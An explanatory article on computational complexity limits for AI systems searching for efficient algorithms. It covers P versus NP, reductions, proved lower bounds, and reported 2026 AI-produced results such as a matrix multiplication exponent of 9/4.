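# Computational complexity limits on AI systems finding efficient algorithms

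## What does it mean for a problem to be computationally hard?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. It grew in the 1960s out of computability theory, which asks whether any mechanical method can solve a problem at all. For nearly every problem of practical interest, one can. Complexity theorists ask whether any method can do so in a reasonable time, and for certain problems they try to prove that none can. AI systems now help search for faster algorithms, and such a proof applies to them as much as to human programmers. But many of the limits that people call known have not been proved, and are only assumed or based on a long record of failed attempts.

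### Problems, instances and running time

A problem, in the technical sense, is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the input is a list of cities, the distances between them and a budget, and the question is whether a round trip within the budget can visit every city once. A particular list of 40 cities, with its distances and budget, is an instance of the problem. An algorithm for a problem is a step-by-step procedure that ends with the right answer on every instance. One problem can have many algorithms. Course notes from the U.S. Naval Academy give the example of insertion sort and merge sort, which put a list in order by different procedures. A heuristic is a method that often works well but has no useful guarantee that covers every input.

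The input size, written n, is the length of an instance, such as the number of cities or the number of variables in a formula. For a problem about whole numbers, it is the number of digits. Trial division, which looks for the factors of a number by trying every smaller number in turn, therefore takes about 2^n steps on a number with n binary digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a binary number of 60 digits already exceeds the age of the universe in seconds.

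The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the input size n. Instances of the same size can differ greatly, so theorists usually quote the worst case, which is the time for the slowest instance of size n. Average-case analysis looks at typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. Theorists also drop constant factors and describe how the number of steps grows for large n, which gives the asymptotic running time. For example, an algorithm runs in time O(n²) if, for some constant c, it takes fewer than c × n² steps for every sufficiently large n. At one step per nanosecond, three common growth rates give the following running times.

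| Steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.1 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| n³ | 1 microsecond | 125 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 2^n | 1 microsecond | 13 days | about 4 × 10^13 years |

The last entry is roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Better hardware hardly helps, because a machine a thousand times faster can increase n by only ten when running the 2^n algorithm for the same time. Complexity theorist Aaronson's *2^n is exponential, but 2^50 is finite* makes this point about a record simulation of quantum circuits. Some people had put the practical limit at 40 quantum bits. A group mostly at IBM reached 49 and beyond with a lot of computing power and some clever tricks, but the problem remained exponential.

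A single algorithm with a known running time gives an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem it solves. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can beat a certain running time. Lower bounds are usually much harder to establish, because the proof must cover infinitely many algorithms, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Every lower bound also depends on a model of computation, which fixes the operations an algorithm may use and how many steps each one counts as. The textbook model is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. An ordinary computer can jump to any place in its memory. A Turing machine can simulate it, but T steps on the computer may take about T³ steps on the Turing machine. So whether a problem takes n² or n³ steps can depend on the model. Whether the number of steps grows polynomially (as n raised to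 a fixed power) or exponentially is the same for both machines, which is one reason the theory emphasizes that distinction.

### P, NP and a reduction worked in full

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid is evidence that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, and it can be checked quickly even though it may take a long time to find. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can work out the answer in polynomial time needs no evidence. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*.

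3-SAT is a standard example of a problem in NP. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With n variables there are 2^n choices, and checking any one takes a single pass through the formula.

Clique looks like a different problem. Given a network of dots and lines and a number k, the task is to decide whether the network contains k dots that are all joined to one another. Fortnow and Gasarch give the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other.

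A reduction translates instances of one problem into instances of another, so that a fast algorithm for the second gives a fast algorithm for the first. The reduction from 3-SAT to clique, which the University of Edinburgh's *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* sets out in general form, fits on a formula of two clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or z)

The network has one dot for each entry, with x, y and z on the left for the first clause and not-x, not-y and z on the right for the second. A line joins two dots if they belong to different clauses and do not contradict each other. Seven of the nine left-right pairs are joined, because x contradicts not-x and y contradicts not-y. The problem is then to decide whether the network has a clique of size 2, with one dot for each clause.

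If some assignment makes the formula true, such as x true and y and z false, then each clause has at least one true entry. Choosing one true entry from each clause, here x on the left and not-y on the right, gives a clique, because entries that are true together cannot contradict each other and so a line joins them. Conversely, any clique of size 2 gives an assignment that makes the formula true. No line joins two dots from the same clause, so the clique must contain one entry from each, and these entries do not conflict, so both can be made true. For example, if the clique is y on the left and z on the right, setting y and z to true satisfies both clauses whatever x is. In contrast, no choice of x satisfies the formula (x or x or x) and (not-x or not-x or not-x). All nine pairs conflict, so the network has no lines and therefore no clique of size 2.

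The same recipe turns m clauses into 3m dots and a search for a clique of size m. A formula with 100 clauses becomes 300 dots and at most 44,550 lines, which a computer can draw almost at once. The translation doesn't solve the formula, but because it is fast, a fast algorithm for clique would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. So if 3-SAT has no fast algorithm, clique has none either.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. According to Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin introduced the idea independently, and Cook's 1971 paper showed that satisfiability of logical formulas is NP-complete. A year later, Richard Karp published a list of 21 such problems, covering subjects such as cliques and travelling salesman tours. Karp (2010) recalled in *Reducibility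 Among Combinatorial Problems* that most of the reductions were easy to find. The list of known NP-complete problems has since grown to tens of thousands, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for all.

### Why the solver makes no difference

None of these definitions mentions who or what solves the problem. Aaronson (2011) wrote in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that "intractable" problems are generally ones that experience suggests are "at least as hard for humans as for computers". Aaronson (2017) adds in *P ?= NP* that if P and NP differ, the limit holds for all classical digital computation and plausibly for human brains.

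The definitions apply directly to AI systems. A trained neural network is a program that combines its input with stored numbers, called weights, using ordinary arithmetic, and any code it writes is also a program. Running the network and then running the code it writes on the instance can be treated as a single algorithm whose running time includes both parts. A theorem that every algorithm for some problem needs exponential time therefore covers the network, its code and the combination. However, many AI systems make random choices as they run, so a theorem that covers only deterministic algorithms might not apply to them. Fortnow and Gasarch use the fact that neural networks are algorithms to explain why P versus NP is so hard to settle: a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that no possible set of weights, and no other efficient algorithm, can solve a problem like clique.

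How hard a problem is could depend on the physics of the computer, though not on who designs the algorithm. Peter Shor's algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, which follows different rules of computation from an ordinary computer. However, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson reviewed proposals for solving NP-complete problems efficiently, ranging from soap bubbles to quantum computers, and did not believe that any of them would work.

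### Solving an instance and finding an algorithm

Someone may ask an AI system to solve a single instance of a hard problem, such as finding the best route for a delivery round with 20 stops, or to find an algorithm that solves every instance. The system needs to find such an algorithm only once, and it then works for any delivery round.

The travelling salesman problem shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. Trying every order of n cities requires checking up to n! tours (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1). In 1962 Richard Bellman showed how to store the best solutions to smaller pieces of the problem and reuse them, which reduces the time to about 2^n × n² steps. At a nanosecond per step and ignoring constant factors, 20 cities take 77 years by the first method and less than half a second by the second. Both methods take exponential time, so Bellman's discovery did not put the problem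 in P, but it did make every 20-city instance easy to solve.

A lower bound limits how fast an algorithm found by such a search can be, but it doesn't determine how long the search will take. A fast algorithm can exist for centuries before anybody finds it. Mathematicians studied ways of testing whether a number is prime long before there were computers, but the polynomial-time method of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena dates only from the 2000s. An efficient program might even exist but take exponential resources to find. Aaronson's 2011 essay attributes this possibility to the mathematician Gil Kalai, who was thinking of programs that could pass for human in conversation.

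Asymptotic hardness makes sense only for infinite families of instances, because any single instance can be solved quickly by a program that just prints the correct answer. Aaronson makes the same distinction in terms of knowledge. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but cannot quickly name the prime factors of 1591, because they know a good general method for multiplying but not for factoring.

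Insight into one instance can also bypass a slow general method. Suppose a logical formula states that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no sharing. The satisfiability programs Aaronson was considering in 2011 would take an exponential number of steps trying arrangements, but a person sees at once that there are too many pigeons. NP-hardness does not rule out such shortcuts. In *AI and Intro Theory*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2025) describe NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, whereas textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up.

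### How well supported is a claim of hardness?

People call problems "hard" based on results of very different strength. The strongest are theorems that cover every algorithm and rely on no unproved assumption. For example, Aaronson notes in the 2017 survey that perfect play in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of a game, provably takes exponential time. No AI system will find a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, because it describes how the time grows as the board gets larger.

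Much more often, the claim is a conditional lower bound, which depends on an unproved assumption. For example, clique has no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. The reduction behind this result is not in doubt, but the assumption could be false. AI systems refuted several assumptions of this type in October and November 2026, though not P ≠ NP. Once an assumption is refuted, a bound that depends on it is no longer evidence that the problem is hard, even if the proof is correct.

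Other problems count as hard only because nobody has published a fast algorithm for them. Factoring has long been the best-known example. Trying all divisors of an n-digit number takes exponential time, about 2^n steps in Aaronson's rough accounting, and later methods reduced the exponent to roughly the cube root of n. Factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP, since there is strong evidence that it is not NP-complete. The best known algorithm for a problem can go unimproved for decades before someone finds a much faster one. For deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes, the best bound dated from 1983 until László Babai proved a far smaller one, only a little above polynomial. A long-standing record is therefore a much weaker reason than a proof of hardness not to try an AI system on a problem.

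### When asymptotic statements mislead

Asymptotic running times ignore constants, so the algorithm with the better asymptotic running time can be slower at every input size that matters. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes 1.0000001^n steps with one that takes n^1000. The first is exponential and so counts as inefficient, but it is faster until n passes about 260 billion. Such cases are rare in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, very few problems known to be in P have resisted efforts to bring the constant in the running time below 1,000 and the exponent below 7.

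A few rare algorithms, called galactic algorithms, beat simpler methods only on inputs too large ever to occur. Lipton (2010) introduced the idea in *Galactic Algorithms* and credited the name to Ken Regan. Lipton's examples include the algorithms that came from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on forbidden patterns in networks. They run in polynomial time, but their constants are so large that the computer scientist David Johnson said that, for any network that fits into the known universe, he would prefer an algorithm taking n^70 steps.

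Whether an algorithm that needs fewer steps in theory is faster in practice often depends on engineering. Lipton also listed Volker Strassen's method for multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers), which needs about n^2.81 steps where the schoolbook method needs n³. Michael Mitzenmacher, who teaches the method, objected in the comments that it speeds up his students' programs on matrices a few hundred rows wide, and that switching to the schoolbook method helps only for blocks a few tens wide. Others replied that the schoolbook method runs perhaps ten times faster when a programmer tunes it to the hardware. Against tuned code, they reported, Strassen's method is often faster only above 1,000 rows, and then by 10% or less. A claimed speed-up therefore means little without the input size at which it begins and the program it was compared with.

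An impractical algorithm can still change what researchers believe about a problem. Lipton's example is a factoring method with a provably polynomial but enormous running time. Although too slow to break codes, it would show that factoring is not hard in the asymptotic sense.

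## Which limits are proved to hold for every algorithm?

A few limits do not depend on unproved assumptions. The oldest dates from the 1930s and the newest from November 2026, when an AI system settled how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. Each limit holds for every algorithm within some model of computation, so an AI system can get past it only by working outside that model.

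### Programs that contradict themselves

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop on that input. If a program H could solve it, we could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it must therefore run forever if it stops, and stop if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

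The argument does not depend on speed, so a faster computer or a cleverer AI system would not help. However, the theorem rules out only a program that is right in every case. People and AI systems can still prove that a particular program stops, and software tools do so for many ordinary programs.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns adapted the argument to running times in 1965. Their time hierarchy theorem implies, for example, that some problems have an algorithm that takes about n³ steps but none that takes n². Adding a time limit to D produces one such problem. The input is again the text of a program P, padded with blanks to length n. D runs P on this input for up to n³ steps. D answers no if P has answered yes by then, and yes otherwise.

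Suppose a program Q gave the same answers as D but took only n² steps. Imitating Q takes D somewhat more than n² steps, but with enough padding D still finishes within its time limit. D then gives the opposite of Q's answer, so Q does not solve D's problem.

The same construction works for longer time limits, so some problems in P need more than n^100 steps, and some problems need exponential time. The proof covers only deterministic programs, because a single run does not let D reliably reverse the answer of a program that tosses coins. Most theorists believe that coin tosses cannot reduce exponential time to polynomial time, but that belief is not part of the theorem.

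To prove a limit on a more natural problem than D's, theorists need to reduce a problem that provably takes exponential time to it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein published such a reduction in 1981 for the problem of deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position on an n × n board. They showed how to arrange the pieces so that the winner depends on the outcome of an exponentially long computation, so a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. Exponential time is also enough, because a program can list all the positions and work backwards from the checkmates. The proof needs very long games, so it fails if the rules end every game after a number of moves polynomial in n.

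### Sorting, and how to escape its limit

Any algorithm that sorts n different items only by comparing two at a time needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case. The items can start in any of n! orders, and each order needs a different rearrangement, so the algorithm must distinguish all of them. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and 2^k must therefore be at least n!.

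Ten items can be arranged in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders. Twenty-one comparisons have only 2,097,152 possible patterns of results, which is too few to distinguish all the orders, while 22 have 4,194,304. Every method that sorts by comparisons therefore needs at least 22 in the worst case, and a method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 needs exactly 22. A lower bound can be correct even if no algorithm reaches it. For twelve items, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 29, but a computer search in the 1960s showed that the true minimum is 30.

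For large n, log2(n!) is about n × log2(n) − 1.44n. Sorting a million items by comparisons therefore takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort never uses more than 18.95 million. So no AI system will find a comparison method that reduces merge sort's worst-case number of comparisons at this size by more than about 2.4%. It could still find one that uses memory better or is faster on lists that are already partly in order.

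The limit applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing items, so it does not cover radix sort, which reads the items' digits instead. To sort 52, 31, 57 and 12, radix sort first puts the numbers into ten bins by last digit and collects them in order, which gives 31, 52, 12, 57. It then does the same by first digit, keeping numbers in the same bin in their current order, and gets 12, 31, 52, 57. A million six-digit numbers take six passes this way. With a thousand bins, one for each three-digit combination, they take two passes, or two million placements, which is far fewer than 18.49 million comparisons.

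### Limits on the number of queries

Changing the hardware can also change the model of computation. Suppose a program must find the one marked item among N, using only queries that check whether a given item is marked. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 queries on average. A quantum computer can query a weighted combination of many items at once, and Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds the marked item with about 0.79 × √N queries. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that every quantum algorithm needs at least a constant times √N queries.

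The proof that a quantum computer needs around √N queries to find one marked item among N starts with a run in which no item is marked. The algorithm's queries spread a limited amount of weight over the N items, so at least one item gets very little. With far fewer than √N queries, marking that item hardly changes the computer's final state, so the algorithm cannot reliably detect the mark.

For a problem with 2^n candidate solutions, Grover's algorithm reduces the search from about 2^n queries to about 2^(n/2). With n = 100, that is a reduction from about 10^30 to about 10^15, but the search still takes exponential time. The limit of about 2^(n/2) queries applies only if the program can do nothing but test whether each candidate works. It doesn't apply to 3-SAT, where an algorithm can also read the formula, or to factoring, where Shor's algorithm uses the structure of whole numbers.

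In November 2026 an AI system proved a related conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that if a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits with few queries, an ordinary computer can answer it for most strings with at most polynomially more queries. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, most researchers had not expected larger quantum speed-ups of this kind to exist.

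Counting queries also gives limits in optimization. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so any point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest overall. In July 2026 a researcher working with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 obtained a proof that minimizing a convex function of d variables takes on the order of d² queries when the function's steepness is bounded and a program can only ask for its value at chosen points. An algorithm about 30 years old already achieves this, so the AI-made proof showed that no algorithm's query count can grow more slowly. If a program can also ask for the slope along each variable, it gets d more numbers from each query, and long-known methods then need only on the order of d queries.

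### Strassen's seven products

Matrix multiplication is the fullest example because researchers now know both what algorithms can achieve and what they cannot. The schoolbook method uses n³ multiplications to multiply two n × n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that ω is at most 3, because of the schoolbook method, and at least 2, because any algorithm must output n² entries.

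In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 3 is not the answer. Take a first matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), and a second with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The schoolbook method uses eight products, such as ae and bg for the top left entry. Strassen's method uses seven:

- M1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- M2 = (c + d)e
- M3 = a(f − h)
- M4 = d(g − e)
- M5 = (a + b)h
- M6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- M7 = (b − d)(g + h)

Additions and subtractions then give all four entries. The top right entry, for instance, is M3 + M5 = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. The others are M1 + M4 − M5 + M7 (top left), M2 + M4 (bottom left) and M1 − M2 + M3 + M6 (bottom right).

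The method never swaps the order of two factors, so a, b and the rest can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a program cuts each into four 512 × 512 blocks, uses the seven formulas, and computes each of the seven block products the same way. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) gives the bound T(n) ≤ 7T(n/2) + O(n²) on the number of operations for n × n matrices, where the last term covers the additions. Multiplying 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes ten halvings and therefore 7^10, or about 282 million, multiplications, compared with 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, for the schoolbook method. In general, the method takes 7^(log2 n) = n^(log2 7), or about n^2.81, multiplications.

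Multiplying 2 × 2 blocks takes at least seven products, so later researchers looked for savings in larger blocks. A scheme that multiplies v × v blocks with r products gives the exponent log r / log v.

### From 2.81 to 2.25

*When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) lists most of the records that followed. The last two records it lists before OpenAI's differ only in the fourth decimal place.

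| Year | ω is at most | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.808 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2012 | 2.3729 | Vassilevska Williams |
| 2020 | 2.37286 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Alman, Duan and four colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind and three universities |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

From the late 1980s until August 2026, every record came from the laser method. It starts with an algebraic computation that takes few operations but is not itself a matrix product. It combines many copies of this computation and sets parts of the result to zero, until only separate matrix products remain. Choosing which parts to keep is a difficult optimization problem, and the quality of the resulting bound depends on that choice.

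In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) applied machine learning to that optimization problem. They rewrote it to run in parallel on modern hardware, which let them adjust about 7 million numbers, compared with about 25,000 in earlier work. That alone lowered the bound on the exponent by about 0.0001. They then used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, to refine their optimizer, which brought the total reduction to 0.00016. For matrices with a million rows, a reduction of that size would save about 0.2% of the operations, ignoring constants.

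Many researchers still hoped that the true value was 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". The laser method could not have proved this, because in 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that a broad family of such methods could never get below about 2.3078. Their result did not rule out a better algorithm found by other means, which is how OpenAI obtained its bound of October 2026.

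### How the 9/4 algorithm works

OpenAI's proof starts from polynomials. The polynomial 3 + 5z has two coefficients, 3 and 5. To multiply a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients, a program can evaluate both at *a* + *b* − 1 points, multiply the values at each point, and work out the product from the results. This takes only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications, not counting those by fixed constants, while the schoolbook method takes *a* × *b*. Multiplying a single number by a polynomial with *b* coefficients is also the simplest kind of matrix product, because it is the same as multiplying the number by a row of *b* numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains that the proof starts with efficient multiplications of long polynomials and packs multiplications of shorter ones into them until what remains is matrix multiplication.

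Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives the packing step in a simple form. Let A and P1 to P6 be polynomials with two coefficients each, and suppose a program has to find all six products AP1 to AP6. It first forms five combinations, E1 = P1 − zP2, E2 = P2 − zP3 and so on up to E5 = P5 − zP6, and multiplies each by A. It then adds the results, shifting each one place further than the last:

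AE1 + z × AE2 + z² × AE3 + z³ × AE4 + z⁴ × AE5 = AP1 − z⁵ × AP6

The terms in between cancel, leaving AP1 in positions 0 to 2 of the sum and the other term in positions 5 to 7, so the program can read AP1 directly. Since AE1 = AP1 − z × AP2, it can then work out AP2, and the remaining products in the same way, getting six products from five multiplications.

This saves nothing yet, because each E has three coefficients where each P had two. But positions 3 and 4 of the sum are empty, and the program can use them. It takes another polynomial Q with three coefficients, multiplies it by a tiny quantity ε, and adds one coefficient of the result to the last place in each of E1, E2 and E3. The sum now also contains εz² × AQ. The middle two coefficients of AQ fall in the empty positions, and dividing by ε recovers them. Everywhere else, Q's contribution vanishes as ε goes to zero, and a standard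 technique removes ε from the final algorithm. The same five multiplications, on polynomials no longer than before, now give a seventh output.

With longer polynomials, c multiplications give c + 2 outputs, so the number of outputs grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c. The price is that the polynomials get longer, by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. Pass repeats the step in many variables, and combines three versions of it to shrink all three dimensions of the matrix product. This gives every exponent above

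(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The formula gives 2.367 for c = 10, which is already below the record of August 2026, and 2.261 for c = 100. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The result is a scheme like Strassen's, with a fixed and very large block size, which a program applies to blocks within blocks.

OpenAI's proof covered only the complex numbers, and it used an abstract theory of Strassen's to show that fast algorithms exist without giving one explicitly. Human researchers filled both gaps within a month. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every field (a number system with the usual four operations). *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, as does Pass. Pass calls the result "galactic" because its constants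 are enormous.

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. In October this was again only a limit on a method, so ω could still have been 2. For some rectangular matrices, the ingredients do reach the ideal of roughly one operation for each entry of the result. With them, multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes about n⁴ operations.

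### Why no algorithm can beat 9/4

Before November 2026, nobody had proved that ω is greater than 2. The best lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n² multiplications, exceeded n² only by a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent. Aaronson had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

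Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument, a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether the items in a list are all different. But a separate part of the proof shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, even when one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. Repeated shrinking would pass that limit, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

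The lower bound applies to arithmetic circuits, which are sequences of additions, subtractions and multiplications on the entries and on constants, fixed in advance regardless of the entries' values. Each operation counts as one unit, and the output must always be the exact product. Programs that read the binary digits of the entries, skip zeros or accept an approximate answer are outside this model, much as radix sort is outside the comparison model.

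The proof checked in Lean shows that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field for circuits of this kind. The preprint's main theorem also allows division, which the Lean proof does not cover. The difference is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed over infinite fields without changing the exponent. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof, which has about 258,000 lines, and ran it through two separate checking programs. Both accepted it, with no missing steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

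A reduction extends the new limit to other problems, this time without any unproved assumption. Two n × n matrices A and B can be placed in a 3n × 3n matrix made of nine blocks. The three diagonal blocks are identity matrices (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), A is to the right of the first, B is to the right of the second, and the remaining blocks are all zeros. The inverse of this matrix has the product AB in its top right block. A circuit that inverted matrices with an exponent below 9/4 could therefore multiply them with the same exponent, which is impossible.

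The proof also implies a result that OpenAI had not pointed out. It concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates such as "and" and "or" that work on single bits. For problems like testing whether all the items in a list are different, known lower bounds on the number of gates had never exceeded a constant times the input size, n. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the preprint implies a bound of n times a power of log n, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a New Scientist report. OpenAI had not formalized the step from its own networks to Boolean circuits, so Go Check Yourself proved that step in Lean. The proof shows only that the power is above zero. A proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would need a bound that outgrows every polynomial.

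### What the exponent means for a real computer

The exponent still allows a lot of improvement at ordinary matrix sizes. The preprint also gives a lower bound for each n of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The Lean proof does not cover this bound. For n = 1,024, the bound is about 3 million, while Strassen's method uses 282 million, about 95 times as many. Better schemes may exist in that gap. AI systems have searched for such schemes for small matrices.

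Operation counts also leave out much of what determines a program's speed. Processors often spend more time moving numbers in and out of memory than multiplying them, and chips for neural networks have special circuits for schoolbook multiplication of small blocks. The new algorithms have far larger constant factors than Strassen's method, and Maier expects that the 9/4 result won't change practical computing.

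### Integer multiplication and the Fourier transform

Most researchers had guessed too low for matrices, but a popular guess for whole numbers turned out to be too high. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that a program could multiply two n-bit numbers in O(n log n) steps on single bits, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found such an algorithm in 2019. This was plausibly the best possible, but nobody had proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes O(n (log n)^(1−κ)) steps, where κ is 2^−82. According to a Google answer relayed in the Computational Complexity post, volunteers have since verified the algorithm in Lean and raised κ to 2^−14.38.

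Even the larger κ is only about 1/21,000. If the constant factors were equal, the new algorithm would save 1% of the steps once the numbers had around 2^(2^306) digits. A number that long could not be written down in the physical universe, so this is a galactic algorithm. It still changes the theory, because nobody can now prove that n log n steps are necessary. No one knows how much lower the true figure is.

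The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, the standard method since the 1960s, takes on the order of N log N operations for N samples. On 24 November OpenAI proved that circuits of linear gates, which can only add and scale numbers, need N (log N)^(1/2) operations, up to a correction in the exponent that vanishes as N grows. Aaronson stresses that the proof gives both an algorithm and a matching lower bound. For a million samples, log2(N) is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so if the constant factors were equal, the new method would need between a fifth and a fourth of the operations.

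## What does the open P versus NP question leave undecided?

None of the limits proved so far rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT or any other NP-complete problem. Only a proof of P ≠ NP would do that, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as open on 3 December 2026. An answer would only partly settle which algorithms an AI system could find, because P and NP are defined by worst-case running time, and an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as fast.

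### If P = NP

In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps. Gödel saw that it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. A practical algorithm for 3-SAT would make such a machine possible, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. The same algorithm would find optimal schedules and small circuits, and it would break the encryption that protects online payments. Fortnow expects faster progress on hard problems such as curing diseases, but Gasarch, in a comment under the post, doubts that civilization would come through the period of broken encryption well.

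All of this assumes a small polynomial. If the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT took n^20 steps, P would equal NP, but nothing would change in practice. The algorithm would be slower than trying all 2^n assignments until n reached 144, and by then either method would need more than 10^43 steps.

A proof of P = NP could also show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that runs all possible programs side by side, halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of its length, and checks their answers. If any program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, Levin's program does too, at least for satisfiable formulas. A proof of P = NP would therefore show that Levin's program runs in polynomial time. But if the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's may take about 2^1000 times as long, so people or AI systems would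 still have to find a usable algorithm.

### If P ≠ NP

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out any program that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. It would not show that these problems take exponential time. For example, 3-SAT could still have an algorithm that takes n^(log2 log2 n) steps, which grows faster than every polynomial but is at most n^5 for n up to 2^32 (about 4 billion). The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI systems refuted in October 2026, was the stronger claim that 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn).

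An algorithm could also be fast on nearly all inputs and slow on a few. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, satisfiability programs and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about. Nor would P ≠ NP prove that any encryption is secure, because secure encryption needs keys that are typically hard to break, not just hard in the worst case.

The class P concerns single programs that handle all input sizes, but someone could train a separate neural network for each size. P ≠ NP alone would not exclude a family of such networks that solves 3-SAT and grows only polynomially. Ruling that out requires proving a stronger statement, that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Most researchers believe this too, but it is also unproved.

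### How strong is the evidence that they differ?

In Gasarch's polls of researchers, the share who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019. Their confidence comes mostly from experience, some of which is better evidence than the rest.

Since 1971, no published polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem has held up. But nobody has proved P ≠ NP either, and a failed search is weak evidence when the searchers may have lacked the right idea. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT has no subexponential-time algorithm, had survived 27 years of attempts when AI systems refuted it.

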